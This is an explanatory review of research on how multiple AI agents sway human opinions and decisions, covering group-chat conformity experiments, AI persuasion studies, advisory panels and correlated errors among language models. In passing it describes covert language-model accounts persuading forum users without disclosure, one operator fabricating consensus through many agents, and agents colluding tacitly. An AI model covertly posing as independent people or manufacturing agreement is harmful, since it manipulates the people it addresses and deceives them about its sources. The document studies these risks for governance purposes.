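# How groups of AI agents influence human decisions, and how they could be governed

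## Agents, groups of agents and influence on a decision

Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers all study how AI systems influence human decisions. Part of this work examines the influence of multiple AI agents, as when a person hears from several AI systems, reads a forum where some posters are programs, or leaves a choice to software that deals with other software. Since the mid-twentieth century, social psychologists have studied how human groups sway their members, but experiments that replace the group with language models are recent. These experiments take their terms partly from social psychology and partly from engineering, so the terms need some care.

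### Agents, principals and operators

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, uses this loop to distinguish agents from ordinary language models. For example, a scheduling assistant asked to book a dentist's appointment checks the calendar, tries the clinic's booking page, finds Tuesday full and tries Wednesday. Words like "plan" describe a pattern in the software's output and do not imply understanding or intent. Experimenters often use "agent" more loosely, for any chatbot with a role in a group chat.

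The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, here the patient with the toothache. The operator is whoever runs an agent or a set of agents, openly or not. An airline that puts a customer-service agent on its website is an operator. It is also the agent's principal, since the agent follows the airline's instructions, not the passenger's. The passenger may well forget this during a helpful conversation.

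A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose outputs affect one another or reach the same people. Such a system can arise without anyone planning it. For example, when two colleagues' assistants both edit a shared calendar, one may move a meeting and the other may rearrange the afternoon around it. Reid and colleagues define the term more narrowly, to cover only agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The wider definition is more useful for studying human decisions, because three chatbots that never exchange a message can still influence a person's decision by giving the same answer.

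When Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely built systems of connected ones. The main exception was coding tools that split a job among parallel workers. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect large populations of agents, partly because software is easy to duplicate and a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. They therefore call multi-agent systems core to transformative AI.

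### What it means to influence a decision

Influencing a person's decision means changing the options they see, the evidence they have about those options, the social pressure on them, or the final act, such as a signature or a payment. When someone is choosing a hotel, an agent that shows them three hotels out of two hundred changes the options. A chatbot that supplies figures on crime in the neighbourhood changes the evidence, and a group chat in which everyone else has already picked the hotel by the station adds social pressure. An agent with the traveller's card details can change the final act by preparing a booking that needs only a tap.

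Part of this division is familiar from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguished manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation, and treated coercion and persuasion separately. Influence covers all of these. An honest, well-argued message and a rigged set of options both influence a decision, and whether the influence is objectionable is a separate question.

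Evidence and social pressure are hard to separate when the source is a group, because a unanimous group supplies both. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the standard distinction. It defines informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as an influence to conform to another's positive expectations, where meeting them brings approval and failing to meet them brings alienation. A person under informational influence changes a view because others' agreement looks like evidence, while a person under normative influence goes along to fit in or avoid friction, which can happen without any change of belief.

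Their experiment separated the two influences. They gave 101 students a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants pick the one of three lines that matches a given line. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 cards the other participants unanimously gave a wrong one. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition and saw only bulbs that supposedly showed three other people's answers but were controlled by an accomplice. Over two rounds, students followed the false majority an average of 5.92 times out of 24. When the experimenters told other students that they formed a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. The bulbs gave the same information in both versions, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence. Although the two samples were small (15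 and 13 students), the difference was large.

Two details of that study matter for AI. The majority was a row of lights that one person controlled, so the study was an early test of what is now called fabricated consensus, in which accounts under one operator's control create the appearance of wide agreement. Committing to an answer first also protected people from the majority's influence. Students in the anonymous version who first wrote down their own answer, on a sheet they knew nobody would collect, followed the false majority only 1.37 times on average.

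Machines can readily exert informational influence, because it requires only that a person takes the source to know something. It is less obvious that they can exert normative influence, since it is unclear why anyone should care what a program expects of them, but there is some evidence that people do. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation to Save the Children in a simulated group chat with several chatbots. Participants whose chatbots were presented as members of their own group rated the subjective norm (roughly, the sense that others expect one to give) at 6.29 on average, against 5.38 among those with out-group chatbots. The ratings measure the kind of pressure Deutsch and Gerard had in mind, although a rating of felt pressure is weaker evidence than a changed donation.

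### Four routes from many agents to one decision

Several agents may address one person, as when someone puts the same question to three chatbots. Experimenters reproduce this situation in group chats. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which each participant talked with three AI agents and recorded an opinion and a level of confidence after every round. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant while two agreed. In the last, one agent opposed the participant at first and gradually won over the others until the majority had changed sides. The conditions differ in how many agents take each side, which cannot vary in this way with a single chatbot.

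One operator may pose as many people. Researchers at the University of Zurich did something similar on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They posted comments written by a language model without telling the forum's users. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics these covert agents used. The researchers eventually discontinued the experiment. Unlike a person who consults three chatbots, readers in such a forum do not know that they are dealing with software, or that separate names may lead back to one source.

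Agents may also join a group as members alongside humans, on equal terms. Economists study cooperation with a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played this game in groups of four, with the fourth member labelled as either an AI or a human. The group's overall behaviour predicted cooperation and the label did not, at least when players saw only the group's anonymous total. The experimenters had expected people to cooperate less with the AI.

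Finally, agents may prepare or carry out choices for people. Hammond and colleagues point to groups of agents that already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders. In everyday cases, agents may shortlist job applicants or send someone a stream of requests for approval. They can influence a decision without presenting an argument, by shaping the options or carrying out the final act. A person who has to approve request after request can start approving them by rote, which Reid and colleagues call consent fatigue. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a conversation miss this kind of influence.

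The routes can also feed one another. An agent that shops for one person may rank products by reviews that another operator's agents wrote.

### Three sources of coordination

Agents coordinate when they act alike or act together, and they can do so for different reasons. For example, three travel assistants that appear unconnected might all recommend the same hotel.

Someone may have designed the agreement. One operator runs all three assistants under different names and has instructed them to push the hotel.

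It may instead have arisen as the assistants adapted to each other. Each assistant reads rankings shaped by the others' bookings, and after some weeks their recommendations converge without their being told to do so. Reid and colleagues describe a similar process in markets as tacit collusion, in which agents converge on a strategy by observing each other's actions.

Or the assistants may share a model. Agents with a common base model, training history or prompt tend to have the same blind spots, a condition known as model monoculture, and can reach the same wrong answer without any contact. Reid and colleagues distinguish a structural pathway to a shared mistake, through correlated errors across a monoculture, from a dynamic pathway, in which agents defer to one another over rounds of exchange.

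The traveller sees three assistants in agreement in every case, but who is to blame depends on how the agreement arose. If it was designed, there is an instruction and a person who gave it. If the agents adapted to one another, every operator may truthfully say that its own instructions were harmless, because the harm came from the interaction. If the agents share a model, the operators may never have heard of one another, and the common cause lies with a developer who had no part in any particular recommendation. Real cases will often combine these causes, since copies of one model can also read and imitate each other's output.

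### What a single chatbot can already do

Claims that groups of agents have more influence than a single agent need a single-agent baseline, and there is a good one for political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. They ran three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977 and more than 91,000 conversations, and they describe the dataset as the largest on AI persuasion to date. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model instructed to win them over to a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

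The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static 200-word message from the same model. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift remained a month later.

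The amount of information in a conversation, measured by the number of checkable claims, explained an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. A prompt that told the models to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a bare instruction to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive set-ups the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, about four times the average, but 29.7 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent overall. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to fabricate information made more false claims and persuaded no better.

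These shifts are large by human standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6 points). This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much material it can present to a reader in a given time.

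The messages that best change people's opinions may not be the best at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. Across 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The fact-heavy prompt changed attitudes most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. In exploratory analyses, the gain in signatures was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. All participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. The researchers suspect that outside a survey, the main obstacle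 is getting people to engage with a persuasive AI at all.

Groups of agents might add influence by reaching people in settings they already use. Few people will volunteer for a nine-minute political argument with a chatbot, but many already read forums, work in teams and approve what software has prepared for them. Unlike one chatbot, a group can also appear to corroborate a claim from separate sources and create the sense that others expect something. Producing more text is less likely to add influence, because a single model can already write faster than anyone reads. Three agents that make more claims than one should persuade more for that reason alone, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of information constant and vary only the number of agents.

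## Several agents addressing one person

Suppose someone who opposes self-driving cars hears five arguments for them, either all from one agent or one each from five agents. The arguments are the same, so if the person's view shifts more after hearing five agents, the extra shift comes from the number of agents and their agreement. This extra influence is called group pressure. The influence a single agent could have had with the same arguments is persuasion by better arguments.

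Group pressure can work in both of the ways Deutsch and Gerard distinguished. A listener may treat five agreeing agents as five pieces of evidence, or may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with them.

### Asch's experiments, compliance and conversion

The usual benchmark for group pressure among humans is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch placed one real participant among people who were secretly working for him and who, on certain trials, all gave the same wrong answer to the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, report that participants followed the wrong majority on about a third of those trials, and that about three-quarters of them did so at least once. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives the average as 32 per cent, while Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More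 Isn't Always Better*, give 37. The effect peaked with a majority of three and weakened when even one other person sided with the participant. According to *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), later research confirms that conformity rises with a group's size and unanimity but often levels off as the group grows.

If people respond to AI agents as they do to other people, a fourth and fifth agent should add little pressure to agree, and one dissenting agent should make it much easier for a person to disagree with the rest.

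People who follow a group may show compliance, going along in public while privately keeping their own view, or conversion, changing their minds. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that majorities mostly produce compliance, because people adjust to avoid rejection, so the change comes quickly and often fades. He argued that a small minority that sticks to its position makes others examine the question, and that the few who change their view tend to keep the new one. The effect of a minority is small. In Moscovici's colour-naming experiments, people adopted the minority's label on about 8 per cent of trials.

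The distinction matters because compliance may end when the group chat closes, while a converted person carries the new view into other settings. To tell compliance from conversion, an experimenter has to compare what people say in front of the group with what they say in private, or ask them again weeks later.

### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, held the arguments constant and varied the number of agents. Their 93 participants discussed two questions with the agents: whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents took the participant's side on one question and opposed it on the other. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, and either one agent made all of them or three or five agents took turns. GPT-4 added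 only short replies, such as a question about what the participant had just said. Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a six-point scale before and after the conversations.

When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The 0.67-point gap is sizeable, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but each group had only about thirty people. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads is compatible with a true gap of 0.2 to 1.1 points. There was a difference on video games but none on self-driving cars.

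The single agent was also a weak baseline. It was limited to a script and had no persuasive effect on average, whereas single chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments moved people by several percentage points. Three agents did better than this one, but it remains open whether they would improve as much on a more persuasive agent.

Normative influence was stronger with three or five agents than with one. When the agents disagreed with them, participants rated statements such as having felt that they "had to agree" at 2.94 out of 7 with one agent, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five. In written answers, one participant in the single-agent group mentioned pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One person compared the agents to a high-school clique. Ratings of informational influence did not differ reliably, and the share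 of people who found the opposing arguments convincing showed no trend, at 32 per cent with one agent, 27 with three and 36 with five. Song and colleagues suspect that people think of AI agents as running on the same underlying system, and so hear their agreement as repetition.

Some of the pressure may have come from the host, another agent that ran the discussion. Two participants recalled the host pointing out that the other agents all agreed, and one of these participants briefly felt like an outsider. A host cannot make that remark when there is only one agent, so the conditions differed in more than the number of agents.

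Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. They argue that three agents signalled a consensus, while five felt coercive. This is plausible, but they did not measure reactance, and they found no significant difference between three agents and five. The case for a peak at three rests on three agents, but not five, having a significantly larger effect than one, in groups of about thirty.

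Other results from the same experiment suggest that five agents had more influence. The share of participants who said that opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat rose from 18 per cent with one agent to 29 per cent with three and 37 per cent with five. When the agents took the participant's side, five agents pushed opinions 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 for three, although neither figure differed reliably from the 0.25 for a single agent. Participants in the five-agent group were younger, averaging 32 years old compared with 38 or 39 in the other groups. Within that group, younger participants tended to report more normative pressure, so age may explain some of the high ratings.

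### A majority, a lone dissenter and a spreading minority

Lee and Lee ran the group-chat study mentioned earlier, in which people faced a unanimous majority of three agents, a lone dissenter or a dissenter who gradually won over the other two. The 127 participants were adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person discussed one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family." After each of four rounds, they marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50.

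On questions of value, the arrangement of the agents made no detectable difference. On factual statements, people who faced a unanimous majority moved furthest from their starting positions, 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations further than people who watched dissent spread and about 0.7 further than people with a lone dissenter in the last two rounds.

These figures measure how far opinions moved in either direction. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the three arrangements no longer differed reliably. Among people who faced a unanimous majority of agents on a factual statement, 24 per cent moved consistently against their original opinion, 17 per cent became consistently more attached to it, and 59 per cent went both ways at different points. Forty-six per cent of this group crossed from one side to the other at least once, compared with 26 per cent of those with a lone dissenter and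 37 per cent of those with a spreading minority, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* analyses written comments from the same participants, which help explain the variation. Some people checked the agents' claims and became more confident in their own view. Others, often those who were uncertain at first, moved towards the agents' view after hearing something credible, and others kept going back and forth. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often inferred that someone had coordinated them, and resisted. Some participants with two supportive agents dismissed them as "yes-men" and treated the dissenter as the independent voice. When dissent spread among the agents, some people concluded that new evidence had come in, while others became suspicious when agents changed sides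 suddenly.

The experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* had no single-agent condition, so it cannot show whether three agents influence a participant more than one does. It also does not separate group pressure from the content of the messages, because GPT-4o wrote them and three agents arguing against a participant would normally supply more counterarguments than one. The paper's conclusion that the structure of agreement matters independently of content therefore goes further than the design allows.

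Song and colleagues did find an effect on social issues, but it appeared on the question about video games, which is largely about cause and effect, and not on whether to allow self-driving cars. Both experiments would fit the idea that agreement among agents influences people more when they think there is a right answer. This is only a suggestion, because one of the experiments covered just two topics.

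### Whether people go along or change their minds

After each discussion, Lee and Lee asked participants to rate their compliance (whether social pressure had made them answer differently from what they believed) and their conversion (whether their belief had actually changed). Neither rating differed by arrangement of agents. Across the three arrangements, compliance averaged 2.2 and conversion 4.6, with higher numbers meaning more. People who were more accepting of AI reported more of both.

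Self-reports are a weak measure for this purpose, because many participants changed their answers and later insisted they had not been swayed. That may reflect a real private conviction or a failure to notice the change. Lee and Lee also see signs of conversion in the lone-dissenter group, where 33 per cent (14 people) moved consistently towards the dissenter on factual statements, compared with 24 per cent (10 people) who moved consistently towards the majority. The session lasted about half an hour and had no follow-up, so the study cannot show whether any change persisted.

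Participants rated the agents in the lone-dissenter group as much more trustworthy and useful than the unanimous majority. Lee and Lee interpret the higher ratings as credit for principled dissent. But the ratings average all three agents, two of which agreed with the participant, and people may simply like agents that take their side.

Private written answers give better evidence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave moral dilemmas to 165 people, most of whom heard answers that went against common moral judgement. Some heard them on a video call from six people working for the experimenters. Others heard them from a single supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. It gave either an answer alone or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Everyone who heard these answers said their own answer aloud and then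 wrote one down privately.

The AI that gave reasons moved people about as much as the six humans did, and the AI that gave bare answers moved them less. Spoken answers differed from written ones 56 per cent of the time in the human group, 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that did not. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the human majority mostly produced compliance, while the reasoning AI changed people's minds. The gap between spoken and written answers is strong evidence of compliance in the human group. The evidence of conversion in the AI group is weaker, since people wrote their answers just after speaking and may have wanted to be consistent. There was also only one AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a group of agents would make people say things they do not believe.

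Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (2024), reports a compatible result. Humans and AI exerted a similar level of informational influence, but normative influence was stronger in human teams. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that algorithmic advice can still exert normative pressure because workplaces and social settings treat algorithms as legitimate. An employee might follow the software's recommendation because she would otherwise have to explain her decision to her manager. The pressure would then come from the people around her, and even a single system could produce it.

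Song and colleagues' opinion experiment gives mixed evidence of compliance. Participants reported feeling pressure, which suggests they complied, but they recorded their opinions in a survey and not in front of the agents. They therefore had little reason to pretend to agree with the agents, although they may have wanted to please the researchers.

### Small panels of advisers and overreliance

Unlike opinion experiments, tasks with correct answers can show whether following the agents is a mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba used such tasks, and 260 of their 348 participants took part in a comparison of panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone in a 1990s American dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They gave an answer, read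 each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent). People were right 64 per cent of the time without advice.

Three advisers improved accuracy over one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people reached about 73.7 per cent with three advisers, compared with 70.6 per cent with one. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent. On the reoffending task, panel size made no significant difference. Five advisers did not significantly outperform one on any task.

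These gains are modest but useful, particularly on income, where people with three advisers did better than any of the advisers alone. On dating they did not, and someone who copied one adviser throughout would have scored 70 per cent, more than the median person with three advisers.

Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong. The same experiment shows how a unanimous panel encourages it. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority view of a three-member panel.

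| Task | Switched to correct advice, panel unanimous | Switched to correct advice, panel split 2–1 | Kept own correct answer against wrong advice, panel unanimous | Kept own correct answer against wrong advice, panel split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times out of five. When one adviser agreed with them, they kept it more than half the time. Unanimity also made people more willing to take correct advice. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them helped on average, but it hurt in the minority of cases where every adviser made the same mistake. The value of a panel's agreement therefore depends on how often its members are wrong together.

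A single dissenter also made larger panels less persuasive. With five advisers, people switched to a unanimous panel's answer in 67 per cent of reoffending cases where they had first disagreed, but in only 38 per cent when one adviser dissented. The rate fell from 65 to 42 per cent on dating and from 88 to 74 per cent on income, though the income difference was not reliable. When the panel split three to two, people became less confident on income and reoffending, and the advice no longer improved their accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, which some participants described in their comments, and think it explains why five advisers added nothing.

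The researchers did not choose which cases had a dissenter, however. Dissent arose wherever the statistical models disagreed, and those cases may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Showing the same case to some people with a dissenter and to others without one would separate the effect of the dissent from the difficulty of the case.

Tsuchiya and Baba present their findings as a counterexample to the view that people do not treat agreement among AI agents as evidence. Several participants said they had used the majority as a tally. Few felt pushed, and the average rating for pressure from the AI stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The statistical evidence for informational influence is weaker, because people who thought the AI more intelligent followed it more in only two of nine groups. Even so, it makes sense that people treat agreement as information when estimating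 someone's income and feel it more as pressure when giving an opinion.

### An AI listener that gives in first

All the agents so far were persuaders, advisers or supporters, but an agent can also listen alongside the person. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI that urged them to improve their habits. In three of the four conditions, a second AI named Yuu also listened and began by voicing doubts. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns in two of these conditions and was never persuaded in the other. Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant beforehand in the condition where it was never persuaded and in one of the two where it was.

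Participants' own acceptance jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. After a friendly chat with Yuu, participants' attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu was persuaded than when it held out. But a persuaded Yuu, whether or not it had chatted first, did not produce significantly more attitude change than the persuader working alone. The published differences imply that attitude change with the lone persuader was about 0.27 points lower than with a persuaded Yuu that had chatted first, and about 0.16 points higher than with one that had not. The main comparison therefore does not fully support the paper's title. The clearest effect of adding a listener was that a Yuu that held out reduced attitude change by 0.36 points compared with having no Yuu.

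Before the conversation, the survey asked how often people ate regular or balanced meals, and afterwards it asked how often they would like to. Part of the recorded change is therefore the gap between what people did and what they wanted to do. That gap should be similar in every group, so comparisons between groups are still informative.

Sasaki and Inaba gave the extra agent a listener's role partly because extra persuaders can backfire. *Influence of the Number of Agents on Multiagent Persuasion* (Fujiwara, Kobayashi and Kitamura, 2008) tested animated agents that recommended items to take along after getting stranded in a desert. Adding agents led to fewer successful persuasions when people had already chosen their items, but made no difference when they had not yet chosen. In a 2009 experiment that Sasaki and Inaba cite, Fujiwara's group found that adding one-sided persuaders made participants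 feel more alienated and lowered the rate of persuasion. That experiment used far simpler agents than Sasaki and Inaba's, and they did not test for alienation themselves.

### Does influence grow with the number of agents?

The best support for a simple rule that more agents have more influence comes from *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), a workshop paper in which participants discussed two paintings with either one agent or five. Participants who talked with five agents moved significantly closer to the agents' opinion. Few people have a firm view of an unfamiliar painting, so they may have been easier to sway, and the paper lists prior beliefs among the factors that might change the result. Comparing one agent with five also cannot show whether five agents have more influence than three.

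The other experiments do not show influence rising steadily with the number of agents. Song and colleagues found a clear difference between one agent and three, but no clear further gain in measured opinion change with five. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, panel size barely affected how often people followed the advice. People switched to the panel's answer on income 54 per cent of the time with one adviser, 64 with three and 60 with five, differences within the range of chance. Agreement among the advisers mattered far more than their number. Sasaki and Inaba found that adding an agent could lower influence, and Fujiwara's group found the same for people who had already made a choice. A few agreeing agents can move people more than one agent does, but influence does not keep growing in proportion to their number. Asch's human majorities also had their greatest effect with three members.

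It is uncertain how far this holds outside the laboratory. The experiments by Song and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba had only about 25 to 35 people in each group, too few to detect a modest difference between three agents and five. Both also made many comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of their significant results arose by chance. Sasaki and Inaba had 120 people per group but tested only one topic. The sessions lasted an hour or less, and nobody checked weeks later whether opinions had held. None of the experiments included a second human, who might have made the agents easier to resist by supporting the participant, or harder to resist by agreeing with the agents.

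Participants also knew that they were dealing with AI. Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people a three-member panel with human faces, names and a chatty tone, and found no difference in accuracy or reliance compared with the plain panel. This tested human-like style, so it doesn't show how people respond to agents that pass for human. Knowing that the advice came from AI could have affected the results in either direction, because people may give AI advice extra weight if they think it competent, or discount five agreeing agents if they assume that all five are the same program. That discount is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make the same mistakes.

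## How much evidence agreement among AI systems carries

Some participants in the panel experiments counted the AI advisers' answers like votes. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result on how much evidence such a count provides, a theorem about when a group that votes is more reliable than one person.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every group member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members' errors are independent, meaning one member's mistake gives no information about whether another also made one. Under these assumptions, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

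Suppose AI advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. With three advisers, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. With five advisers, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that on half of all questions the five advisers repeat one source, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On those questions five advisers are no more accurate than one. Their overall accuracy falls to about 77 per cent, midway between 84 and 70 and slightly below that of three independent advisers.

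Copying especially reduces the value of a unanimous answer. When five independent advisers agree, they are right 98.6 per cent of the time. When the advisers copy half the time, a unanimous answer is right only 74 per cent of the time, because most unanimous answers come from copying. A four-to-one majority would be right 93 per cent of the time, since a dissent shows that the advisers were not copying on that question. Real advisers don't switch so cleanly between copying and independence, but the example shows how an answer with some disagreement can be more reliable than a unanimous one.

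Independent advisers should disagree often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is almost always right, yet at least two of them dissent on about 61 per cent of questions. If a panel disagrees much less than this kind of calculation predicts, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal advisers, its members probably share errors. A person who has only one unanimous answer cannot run this check, because the advisers would look the same whether they were all right or all wrong.

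Advisers can make the same errors without communicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people often mistake votes that do not influence one another for independent votes. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead all of them. Adding jurors helps the jury interpret the testimony, but even a very large jury can be no more accurate than its shared evidence allows.

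### The effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is the number of independent advisers equivalent to a set of correlated ones. The derivation starts by scoring each adviser 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If each score has variance v, the average score of n independent advisers has variance v/n, which shrinks as n grows.

If the errors of every pair of advisers have a correlation of r, the variance of the total score has n terms of size v, one for each adviser, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent advisers would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives

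m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

How many independent sources a group of AI agents is worth depends on r, the correlation between their errors. Each agent counts in full when r = 0, and the whole group counts as one source when r = 1. At r = 0.6, five agents are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources, and a thousand are worth about 1.7, because the figure approaches 1/r as the group grows.

The formula measures how much the group's average error rate varies, and does not predict how often a majority is right. The five advisers who copy half the time have an error correlation of 0.5, so by the formula they are worth 1.7 sources, yet their majority is right almost as often as that of three independent advisers. The formula also assumes that every pair has the same correlation, or at least that the average describes the pairs well.

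### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It covers 349 models answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models answering about 14,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the rates would have been about 13 and 33 per cent. These rates only cover cases where both models were wrong, so they cannot be used as r in the formula.

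Later studies measure r itself. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers three older models' answers to 568 forecasting questions. The table gives the average error correlations. The effective number for the forecasters is calculated from the formula.

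| Study | Systems | Error correlation | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

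For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though these come from earlier work on other questions.

In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers overall, at 90.9 per cent correct compared with 72 per cent. But nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous.

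Some of this correlation could come from the questions. Independent advisers can also get the same hard questions wrong, and a mistake in the answer key makes every correct model look wrong. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on their main dataset. But Kohli's material includes many sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

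A low effective number of independent evaluations can also come from a poor measure. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that number at 1.6 for a vote by five models. The calculation uses the models' answers without separating out their errors. Models also agree when they are all correct, so the figure probably understates how much evidence the five provide.

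### Why different models share errors

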